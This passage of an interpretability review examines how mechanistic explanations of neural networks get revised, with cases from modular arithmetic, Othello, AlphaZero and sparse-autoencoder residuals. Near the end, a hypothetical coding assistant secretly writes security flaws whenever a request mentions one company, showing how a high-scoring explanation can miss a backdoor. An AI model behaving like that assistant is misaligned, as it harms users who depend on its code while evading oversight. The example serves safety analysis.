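The evidence for two algorithms looked good. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the right answer's score depends on the gap between *a* and *b*. The result was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network, as expected for the pizza algorithm, and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

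At this point the pizza algorithm had not displaced an accepted mechanism, because Zhong and colleagues still thought that the ordinary network used the clock algorithm. They had shown that researchers could not assume that every network that does modular addition uses the clock. They also knew that their list of algorithms was incomplete. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task passed their strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, and they left the rest for others to explain.

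The division into two algorithms soon became an assumption of other research. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites the finding that networks without attention need not use the trigonometric identities. The paper studied a transformer with attention, so it assumed an algorithm based on those identities, and the accepted explanation thus narrowed its hypothesis space.

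### One shape in both networks

In May 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposed a more general description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and only 10 is in both cosets. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller divisors like this, but each frequency still arranges the numbers around a circle, and a neuron can respond to those in one stretch of it. These stretches are the approximate cosets, and the answer is where they overlap. The account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks closely matched this prediction.

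This account treats the clock and pizza algorithms as two ways of carrying out the same plan, and it is so general that it could hardly refute either.

Several of the same researchers went further in December. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that the two supposed algorithms are one. They looked at what the first layer of neurons receives, before ReLU, and compared three possibilities:

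| Form | What the neurons receive, for one frequency | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | cos *w*(*a*+*b*), sin *w*(*a*+*b*) | circle |
| Pizza | cos *wa* + cos *wb*, sin *wa* + sin *wb* | disc |
| Torus | cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb*, sin *wb* | surface of a doughnut |

They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks, one labelled clock and the other pizza. In each, they took a group of neurons that shared a frequency and looked for the directions in which the neurons' inputs varied most. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each network, and the points filled a disc. The neurons in both networks also fired most strongly when *a* was close to *b*, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza.

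Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The torus appeared in a different network design, which passes the two numbers to the neurons side by side instead of combining them first. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that nobody had identified the torus form before. They conclude that the clock form is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

They support this with a theorem. If each neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, and training treats *a* and *b* symmetrically, then the neurons' inputs almost certainly form a disc or a torus rather than the clock's circle. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the measurement that first-layer neurons do receive such sums.

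The paper's appendices make more cautious claims than its main text. A few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks respond to a combined wave in *a*+*b*, so attention does a little of the multiplication. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how sensitive the output is to each of the two numbers, still separates the two designs quite well, though not in every case. The claim that both designs learn the same algorithm is somewhat too strong.

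### How much of the clock is left?

The clock needs a product of waves. A sum of waves doesn't contain one, but the ReLU neurons can supply it. Squaring the sum cos *wa* + cos *wb* gives a term 2 cos *wa* cos *wb*, and ReLU is nonlinear enough to have a similar effect. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced ReLU with squaring in a trained network that adds modulo 23, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they let the neurons pass their inputs on unchanged, accuracy fell to 4%, no better than guessing.

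They also explained how the neurons' outputs combine to give an answer. Each neuron adds a wave that peaks at the right answer, weakened by a squared version of the pizza's first factor, along with some noise. The waves start at different points on the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds them up. False peaks remain at 2*a* and 2*b*, half as high as the true one.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' findings count less against Nanda and colleagues' original account than against Zhong and colleagues' version of it. Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons after ReLU, where products should appear, and never claimed that attention does all the multiplication. The findings contradict the claim that attention adds the angles before the neurons receive them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also did not test the original network, which adds modulo 113.

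It also matters when each alternative became available. The disc was an unconceived alternative in January 2023, since Zhong and colleagues described the pizza as a new procedure later that year. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Zhong and colleagues then assigned the ordinary network to the wrong option, even though they were also considering the right one.

Some researchers still use the old categories. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026) cites both 2023 papers for the view that modular addition "has been fully reverse-engineered". In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026), Sager, Aceituno and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 31 in many different ways and checked each for the clock or the pizza. They used Zhong and colleagues' measure of how little the score depends on the gap between *a* and *b*. Every network came out above 0.97 on this measure, so they ruled out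 the pizza.

A torus should also score high on this measure, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in networks that receive their two numbers side by side. Sager and colleagues' networks receive them the same way. Their test is good evidence against the pizza, but it cannot distinguish the clock from the torus. They also show why a good fit can mislead here. On artificial data, the clock formula explained 81% of the variation in pizza scores, and vice versa.

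### Multiplication and Othello

*The Discrete-Log Clock* also corrects an earlier account of how networks do modular multiplication. Earlier analyses had found that these networks used nearly all the possible frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. The paper attributes this finding to the way researchers had ordered the numbers.

The powers of 3 give the natural order for multiplication modulo 7, which is 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, we add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 12 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 5. A number's position in the list is its discrete logarithm. When the researchers used it in place of the number, the network's many frequencies reduced to a few.

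This is a weaker example of an unconceived alternative than it first appears. The numbers from 1 to 6 form a group under multiplication modulo 7, and Chughtai and colleagues had stated their 2023 account for groups in general. Applying it here would have led to the discrete logarithm.

The Othello case is a clearer example. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal Othello moves from lists of previous moves. It never saw a board. To test whether it tracked one anyway, they trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while the best non-linear probes were wrong on about 2%. The researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a non-linear code.

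They also changed the activations until the non-linear probe decoded a different piece on some square, and the network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This was good evidence that the network used the information the probe decoded.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes to predict instead whether a piece belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The linear probes were now right more than 99% of the time. Adding a vector to the activations changed the predicted moves about as well as the earlier, more complicated intervention.

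The first linear probes failed because they tested for "black" and "white" rather than "mine" and "yours". If one direction in the activations is positive for "mine" and negative for "yours", a black piece is positive on Black's turn and negative on White's, so no fixed reading of that direction can mean "black". A non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining the direction with information about whose turn it is, so it succeeds even with the wrong variable. Li and colleagues had considered both linear and non-linear codes, but their hypothesis space did not include the "mine" and "yours" variable, and better probes for black and white would not have added it.

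### Replacement or refinement?

Each of the four cases changed only part of an earlier account.

| Task | What later work disputed | What it proposed instead | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining permutations | Neurons multiply matrices | Neurons compare vectors from a small set | Which representations the network uses, and that it fails without them |
| Modular addition | Attention adds the angles | Attention mostly passes on a sum of waves, and ReLU neurons do the rest | Numbers on circles, a few key frequencies, scores that peak at *a*+*b* |
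| Modular multiplication | The network uses nearly all frequencies | It uses a few, once we order the numbers by discrete logarithm | That the network represents numbers with waves |
| Othello | A non-linear code for black and white | A linear code for mine and yours | That the network stores the board and uses it to choose moves |

The permutation and addition cases are partly replacements, because the old and new accounts differ on what happens at a particular step. In the multiplication case, the new account describes the same waves in better coordinates. The Othello case is in between, because the old probe decoded the board correctly but the conclusion that the code had to be non-linear was wrong.

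The surviving parts also appear in new settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned to add pictures of numbers. Researchers are also still building on some of the disputed accounts. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), Chen, Hasan and colleagues extended Chughtai and colleagues' matrix account to multiplication modulo 165, where many numbers have no inverse and the original version does not apply.

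Even the claims that have lasted need qualification. In the networks He and colleagues studied, each neuron settles on one frequency, but *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that training need not produce this result in a network with a single neuron. A neuron may instead mix waves of several frequencies.

### Do causal claims last longer?

If Egg's distinction between causes and laws applies here, the claims in the table that some part of a network affects its output should outlast the claims about the algorithm that part belongs to.

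The experimental findings have largely survived disputes about the mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues showed that their network depends on its key frequencies, and none of the later disputes has challenged this. Sager and colleagues found something similar in a different kind of network. Removing the six strongest frequencies cut accuracy to 19%, while removing six at random, as a control, cut it only to 62%. In the Othello network, changing the stored board changes the predicted moves, whichever variables we use to describe the board.

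But a claim about "causal role" can be about whether a component matters or about what it contributes. Claims of the second kind did not last as well. One of them, "attention adds the angles", is the part of the clock account that failed. Zhong and colleagues' evidence for it came from the network's output scores and its sensitivity to each input, neither of which shows what attention passes on to the neurons.

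The Othello interventions similarly succeeded, although later work replaced the description they were based on. They were therefore much better evidence that the network uses a representation of the board than for the original account of how it encodes the board.

Claims of the first kind are also safer partly because they are less informative. A new theory of the algorithm can easily accommodate the finding that a network fails without frequency 14, but it would be harder to fit with a claim about which neuron multiplies what. Stanford's complaint about picking out the reliable parts of a theory in hindsight applies to this table too. A fair test would sort the claims in recent papers into the two kinds now and check them again in several years.

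Even a lasting causal claim about one network may not hold for another. Sager and colleagues changed how training distributes the learning signal among neurons and got the same periodic computation each time, but by their measure it occupied about 154 of the 256 neurons in one version and 254 in another. An accurate list of the neurons that matter in the first network would have left out many that matter in the second.

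### How far does the induction go?

Four cases is a small number, and they are less independent than they look. Three of them concern networks that learn a group's multiplication table or something close to one. Nanda and Chan worked on both the clock account and the first permutation account. The permutation account grew out of the clock account, so a mistake in one could easily have spread to the other.

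If we count only unconceived alternatives, the number shrinks further, to two clear examples and a partial one. The clear examples are the small sets of vectors in the permutation networks and "mine and yours". The disc is a partial example because it was an unconceived alternative to the account of January 2023 but not to the version that Zhong and colleagues defended afterwards. The discrete logarithm is excluded because it was arguably available to anyone who applied an existing theory.

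Nobody has counted how many published mechanisms have survived re-examination, so we don't know how often they fail. If researchers had overturned four of the five they re-examined, we should expect most of the others to fail too, but if they had overturned four of 200, we should mostly trust the rest. There is also reason to think the known cases overstate the problem, because a paper that overturns a famous result attracts attention, while one that checks a mechanism and finds nothing wrong may never appear. Mizrahi makes this objection to Stanford's sample, and it is at least as strong here.

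The opposite bias exists too. Researchers can retrain a modulo-59 addition network hundreds of times and check every input, so overturning someone else's account of it takes little work. Explaining a behaviour in a large language model takes much more, and another team has less reason to repeat it. If few accounts of large models have been overturned, that may only mean that few people have rechecked them.

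It is also unclear whether the simplicity of the tasks should make us expect more or fewer missing hypotheses in large models. Researchers knew all the relevant mathematics of modular addition and had every possible input, yet they still disagreed about the mechanism three years later. This suggests we should expect more missing hypotheses in large models, where researchers have neither advantage. But modular addition has an unusual number of mathematically equivalent descriptions, and researchers will keep finding new ones. There may be fewer ways to describe a mechanism for recalling the capital of France.

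The field's youth also weakens the induction. Stanford's cases are theories that able scientists worked on for decades. The claim that the Othello model represents the board non-linearly lasted only about a year, so it was perhaps never accepted in the sense that Stanford's argument requires. Early mistakes are normal in a new field, and the error rate may drop as methods improve.

This history is therefore too limited to estimate the probability that any particular explanation will fail, but it gives some guidance about where to be careful. In these four cases, the claims that a network uses some piece of information held up, but the accounts of how it computes with that information, or which variables it uses to store it, needed revision.

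## Could a network use concepts that its investigators lack?

The researchers who first studied the Othello network overlooked "mine" and "yours", but they knew what the words meant and could have tested the right variable if someone had suggested it. Other missing hypotheses may be harder to supply. To explain a network, investigators may need a concept that nobody has yet but that people could learn, as Galton needed his "stirp". There could also be explanations that no human would be able to follow, even with teaching.

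The hypothesis space is incomplete in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. A longer or more varied list may include a hypothesis that nobody happened to state. If researchers lack the concept itself, they need a way to extract it from the network and teach it to people. Neither remedy would work for an explanation beyond human understanding, and researchers who encountered one might mistake it for an ordinary unsolved problem.

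### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a concept "alien" if it matters to what a network computes but humans fundamentally cannot understand it. A merely unfamiliar concept doesn't qualify, because effort or a good translation could make it familiar.

The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts play little or no part in networks. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as the knowledge built into it falls within some class of complexity. The weak form limits this to most of the important behaviour. Under either form, people may need a lot of time, memory aids and well-made explanations to reach that understanding.

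The idea comes from an analogy that the physicist David Deutsch drew with computers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps minds that can explain things are universal in a similar way. But someone could work through a network's arithmetic without understanding it, so optimists also need a reason to think that a short, graspable explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and they leave it to others to define the complexity class and to say how to measure "most".

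They do argue that interpretability cannot succeed without some version of the principle, since it is hard to see how researchers could explain a network without understanding most of its concepts. This is convincing if the aim is to explain the whole network. Someone with a narrower aim, such as finding out how a model refuses harmful requests, needs only that mechanism to be intelligible. The weak form is also not enough for some purposes, because a dangerous behaviour could depend on the small part that nobody understands.

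A disproof would count against the principle, but someone would have to formalise the principle first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a sufficiently convincing argument should also lead researchers to consider working on something else. Experience is a poorer guide, because if researchers fail to explain a mechanism for twenty years, an optimist can reply that they need more time or better tools, and the principle allows for both.

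Even the strong form would not make anyone's list of hypotheses complete, because it implies only that an understandable explanation exists, not that anyone has thought of it. Darwin, for example, could easily have understood the common-stock explanation of inheritance, but he did not think of it.

### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that missing concepts are already a practical problem, because humans and machines divide up the world differently, even where the same word seems to fit both. For example, OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", because the familiar word encourages researchers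 to assume that the network draws the line between positive and negative where they would. A new label makes them more likely to remember that they still have to check where the network draws it.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that familiar words may be able to describe any concept, but they think that long descriptions are too clumsy to build on. Someone who had to explain what a house was every time would be unlikely to come up with the concept of a houseboat. Their argument is therefore weaker than their title implies. It gives a reason to think that some hypotheses are awkward to express, and so unlikely to occur to anyone, but not that they are impossible to express.

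They also tried coining words. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open language model from Google, and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, so the model behaved exactly as before whenever the word was absent. Each training example was a request containing the word, with a preferred response and a rejected one.

Their first word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". In their test, Gemma never met the length limits when the request used "ensure", but met them much more often when it used the new word.

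The second word stood for diversity. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number, whereas random guessing has a 69% chance after ten. Adding the new word made the guesses much more varied.

Both of those words carry a human idea to the model. The third was meant to carry an idea from the model to humans. Gemma answered each request several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word for whatever set the best apart from the worst. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" what the word described, but refused when asked for one that was "extremely not", saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Over 50 samples of each kind, its scores for its own answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely"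 and 3.2 for "extremely not".

The refusal suggests that Gemma's concept of a bad answer includes declining to give one. But the researchers had chosen in advance to look for a notion of quality, so the method helped them explore a concept they already suspected was there. They also compared the new word with its negation, which doesn't show that the plain English word "good" would have done worse. And a word that changes the model's output doesn't by itself explain the mechanism behind it.

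### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a better test of whether people can learn a concept they lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players lacked.

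AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones it had considered, on the assumption that some concept explained the preference. They represented this concept as a vector *v* in the network's activations. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations at the same step of the preferred and inferior continuations, the requirement is

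*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

with the inequality reversed for plans that work by avoiding something. Among the vectors that met it, they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. To find advanced ideas, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed about the best move.

This produced many vectors, including some that stood for familiar ideas or fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

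- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. A useful concept should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more accurately than those in the human games did. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

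At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive. The second filter tests for novelty by comparing patterns in AlphaZero's activations, so it can't establish that no player had ever had the idea.

In one example, most strong players would use a rook to continue an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. In another, a grandmaster put a bishop straight on its natural square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn move that makes a later queen sacrifice work, then retreats it to that same square.

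Four grandmasters who had won world championship titles took part. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in total. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

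| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The later puzzles may have happened to be easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers controlled for general improvement in the AI student by also training it on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. Testing the grandmasters on concepts they hadn't studied would have helped separate the two explanations.

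If the gains are real, AlphaZero had learned some things that were missing from human play but that humans could learn. It is less clear that anyone can now describe them. Schut and colleagues admit that what the examples of one concept have in common isn't obvious, and they offer their own descriptions only as best efforts. Players can learn to use an idea from examples without putting it into words, but researchers have to state an explanation of a network before they can test it.

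The study also doesn't show whether AlphaZero has concepts that no human could learn. The first filter was designed to keep concepts that a student could pick up, and the search covered only concepts that a single vector can represent. A candidate could fail because the earlier version of AlphaZero already knew it or because it was useless, so the 97.6% is not an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond humans. The five concepts that brought no improvement are not good evidence of a human limit either, because each had only about four test puzzles and study time was fixed. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint, described AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment could not support that claim, and the published abstract no longer contains it.

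### Do capable networks end up with the same concepts?

Some researchers expect the gap to matter less as models improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that different networks are converging on one statistical model of reality because their training data all comes from the same world. If human concepts are also a fairly good model of that world, networks should become easier to describe in human terms as they improve.

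AlphaZero's training did not reward playing or thinking like a person, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. This is some of the best evidence that a network can learn human concepts without being trained to imitate people.

Huh and colleagues' own evidence covers a wider range of models. Given a thousand captioned photographs, we can find which photographs a vision model represents as most similar to a given one, and which captions a language model represents as most similar to that photograph's caption. Huh and colleagues found that the two kinds of model agree more on these similarities as they get larger. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers do not agree on what the models are converging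 to.

Others doubt the measurements, including Gröger and colleagues (2026). In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing more in common. Searching all the layers of two models for the best match also inflates the score. They shuffled the data to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, then corrected for it. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend in measures of overall similarity then largely disappeared. Larger models still agreed more about which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

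In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the trend, because of how it handles the search for the best-matching layer. They consider it an open question whether overall structure converges. The agreement about neighbours has survived both rounds of criticism.

Hewitt and colleagues reject the optimistic conclusion for a different reason. They argue that models' concepts may have become more like ours as the models caught up with us, but may become less like ours again in a superhuman system, which can do things we don't know how to do. They also mention adversarial examples, in which a change that means nothing to a person completely alters a model's response.

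Agreement between models is weak evidence about missing hypotheses. Two networks can both place "dog" near "wolf" but use that information differently. The clock and pizza accounts both placed the numbers on circles but differed on what the network did next. Models could even converge on a concept that people lack. Every large model would then contain it, and comparing the models would not make it any easier to understand. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that similar representations do not by themselves establish that the models represent one shared reality.

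### Directions, circles and neurons

Researchers can also lose a hypothesis before they ask what anything means, when they decide which parts of a network to describe. Many tools assume that each concept corresponds to one direction in the activations, so that moving further along it means more of the concept. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known example. These are second networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, this can look like letting the data speak for itself, but anyone who uses the method has already accepted that concepts are linear and that only a few are active at a time. (The directions also fail to account for some of the activity.)

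The days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, show what this assumption can hide. If the seven days are evenly spaced and Monday is at angle zero, the position of day *k* is

(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7))

Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 along the first direction, so that direction alone doesn't distinguish them. The two directions together identify every day. But a researcher who lists them as two separate features may not notice that "three days later" is the same rotation from any starting day, and a candidate algorithm for adding days would need that rotation. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists further possibilities that a catalogue of directions would miss, including representations that have no separate features.

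The most heated recent argument is about whether to use individual neurons as units of analysis. In 2023, Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. This was a large part of the case for sparse autoencoders.

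*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread this evidence, including a circuit that Cammarata had helped to discover. It attributes most of the confusion in InceptionV1 to flaws in the network's design and to poor tools. With later improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many neurons that look confused began by detecting one thing and extended to related things. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself".

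These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Other studies provide similar evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

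In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier work described a neuron by the text that makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. The existing automated description of the neuron didn't mention John. Using this approach, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Earlier researchers could also measure a neuron's output, but the form of their descriptions only allowed for the text that came before it.

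*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, found that in the older image model AlexNet, directions that combine many neurons gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than single neurons did. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if we could describe each of those neurons in a phrase, we would still have to work out how they combine.

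Researchers who describe neurons one at a time could miss a circle or a shared direction that no single neuron reveals. In the permutation networks, for example, the coset account fitted nearly every neuron but missed a relation between them. If Cammarata is right, researchers who used only sparse autoencoders were also excluding simple explanations in terms of neurons. It is safest to analyse the same behaviour in several kinds of unit and look for cases where the resulting explanations predict different results.

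### Borrowing hypotheses from linguistics

Another proposal is to restrict the hypotheses to those drawn from a theory of the task, which for language models means linguistics. A grammarian would say that the verb in "the keys to the cabinet are" agrees with "keys", the head of the subject. A cruder rule would make the verb agree with the nearest noun, "cabinet", and give "is". Both rules give the same verb in a simple sentence such as "the keys are", so a researcher who knew no grammar might never think to distinguish them.

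Starting from an existing theory gives investigators a short list of precise hypotheses that people developed for reasons unrelated to the network. Investigators then have less room to adjust their explanation until it fits, and they know which sentences to try. Some theory always guides the choice of method, and an explicit theory is easier to criticise than an assumption built into a tool.

Researchers may find grammar only because they looked for nothing else. A model might choose verbs using a mixture of cues that no linguistic theory names but that matches grammatical number in nearly every ordinary sentence. An alignment map could then pick out "number" with a high IIA and, as with the parasite features, appear to confirm a variable the model does not use. Linguists have not thought of every hypothesis either, and a law of grammar describes which sentences are acceptable, not the steps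 that produce them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use universal grammar as an example of explanation by law, which they contrast with the causal explanations that mechanistic interpretability seeks.

Researchers could reduce the risk by fitting a second variable of the same size to the model's behaviour, without specifying what it should represent, and comparing it with grammatical number on new kinds of sentence. If the unlabelled variable predicts the effects of interventions better, the list of linguistic candidates is probably incomplete, and researchers then have to work out what the variable represents.

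## Does the part an explanation leaves over reveal a missing hypothesis?

An unlabelled variable can do better than a linguist's variable only if the linguist's leaves something unpredicted. An explanation's residual is the part of a network's behaviour or internal activity that the explanation doesn't account for. Measuring the residual is the most direct way to look for an omission, because researchers can do it without knowing what is missing.

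A large residual can have two causes. There may be no good explanation in the hypothesis space, or there may be one that the researchers didn't find:

residual of the chosen explanation = residual of the best explanation in the space + the shortfall from choosing a worse one

Suppose an explanation gets 30% of its predictions wrong. If the best explanation in the hypothesis space gets 28% wrong, more searching can reduce the error by only 2 percentage points, and the researchers need a different kind of explanation. If the best one gets 3% wrong, they need to keep searching the same space instead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the first situation misspecification and distinguishes it from non-identifiability.

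Researchers can rarely calculate the residual of the best explanation, but they can search harder, allow more complex explanations and see whether the residual falls. If it stays high across a class of explanations, the class is probably inadequate. Pîslar and colleagues reasoned this way when they combined several algorithms to explain GPT-2's middle layers.

### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

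A sparse autoencoder has a long list of directions, called features, and describes a model's activations as a combination of a few of them. The residual is the part of the activations that this combination misses.

In 2024, Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. Each accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Researchers call the rest "dark matter", although the review notes that they use the name for several different quantities.

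Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the autoencoders' reconstruction error has any structure. They compared activations from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models with existing autoencoders' reconstructions on about 247,000 tokens. They then fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activations. It predicted about half of the error, though this ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. Larger autoencoders also mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones.

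The predictable part of the autoencoders' error shrank as the list of features grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across autoencoders that used about the same number of features at once, even when one list was many times longer than another. Engels and colleagues infer that the features still to be learned are mostly in the predictable part, which would mean that a longer list will not remove the unpredictable part.

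They also tried a stronger search method for choosing which features to use on each token. It reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part. Adding either part of the error back into the model improved its predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so the unpredictable part was not harmless noise.

The residual is good evidence that the class of explanations is too narrow, because it remains even with longer lists of features and a better search, and it affects the model's output. But the unpredictable error falls when more features can be active at once, so the problem may be the limit on how many can be active rather than the idea of features. The residual also doesn't show what is missing. Some of the model's activity may be dense, meaning that it involves many directions at once, but the review presents this only as a proposal.

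### An explanation that is 98% right

A small residual can contain the behaviour that matters most. Suppose a coding assistant handles 10,000 requests. It puts a security flaw in its code for the 200 that mention a particular company and writes sound code for the rest. According to explanation A, the assistant always writes sound code. Explanation B includes a mechanism that reacts to the company's name, but it describes ordinary coding less accurately than A does.

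| Requests | Number | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,500 |
| Mention the company | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,800 (98%) | 9,700 (97%) |

A scores better, although it misses the one behaviour a safety team would want to know about. Anyone who read A's 200 failures instead of just counting them might notice that they all mention the same company. But reading the failures helps only if the test includes requests that mention the company. If only one request in a million did, a random test of 10,000 would miss them 99% of the time, and A would then score 100%.

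Something similar happens with the usual scores for sparse autoencoders. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies language models in which a few abnormally large activations put most of the variation along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction will score well even if it misses much of the rest. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside the main direction unexplained. These figures are consistent because the variation outside that direction is only about 0.11% of the total, and a third of that is about 0.04%.

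Across the models tested, standard autoencoders left 12–33% of this other variation unexplained. Handling the main direction separately reduced the error by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models.

An explanation can leave more variation unexplained without being a worse account of what the model does. The autoencoders in *ReSAE* (2026) reproduced less of the variation in activations than standard ones, but did less damage to the model's predictions when used to replace several layers at once.

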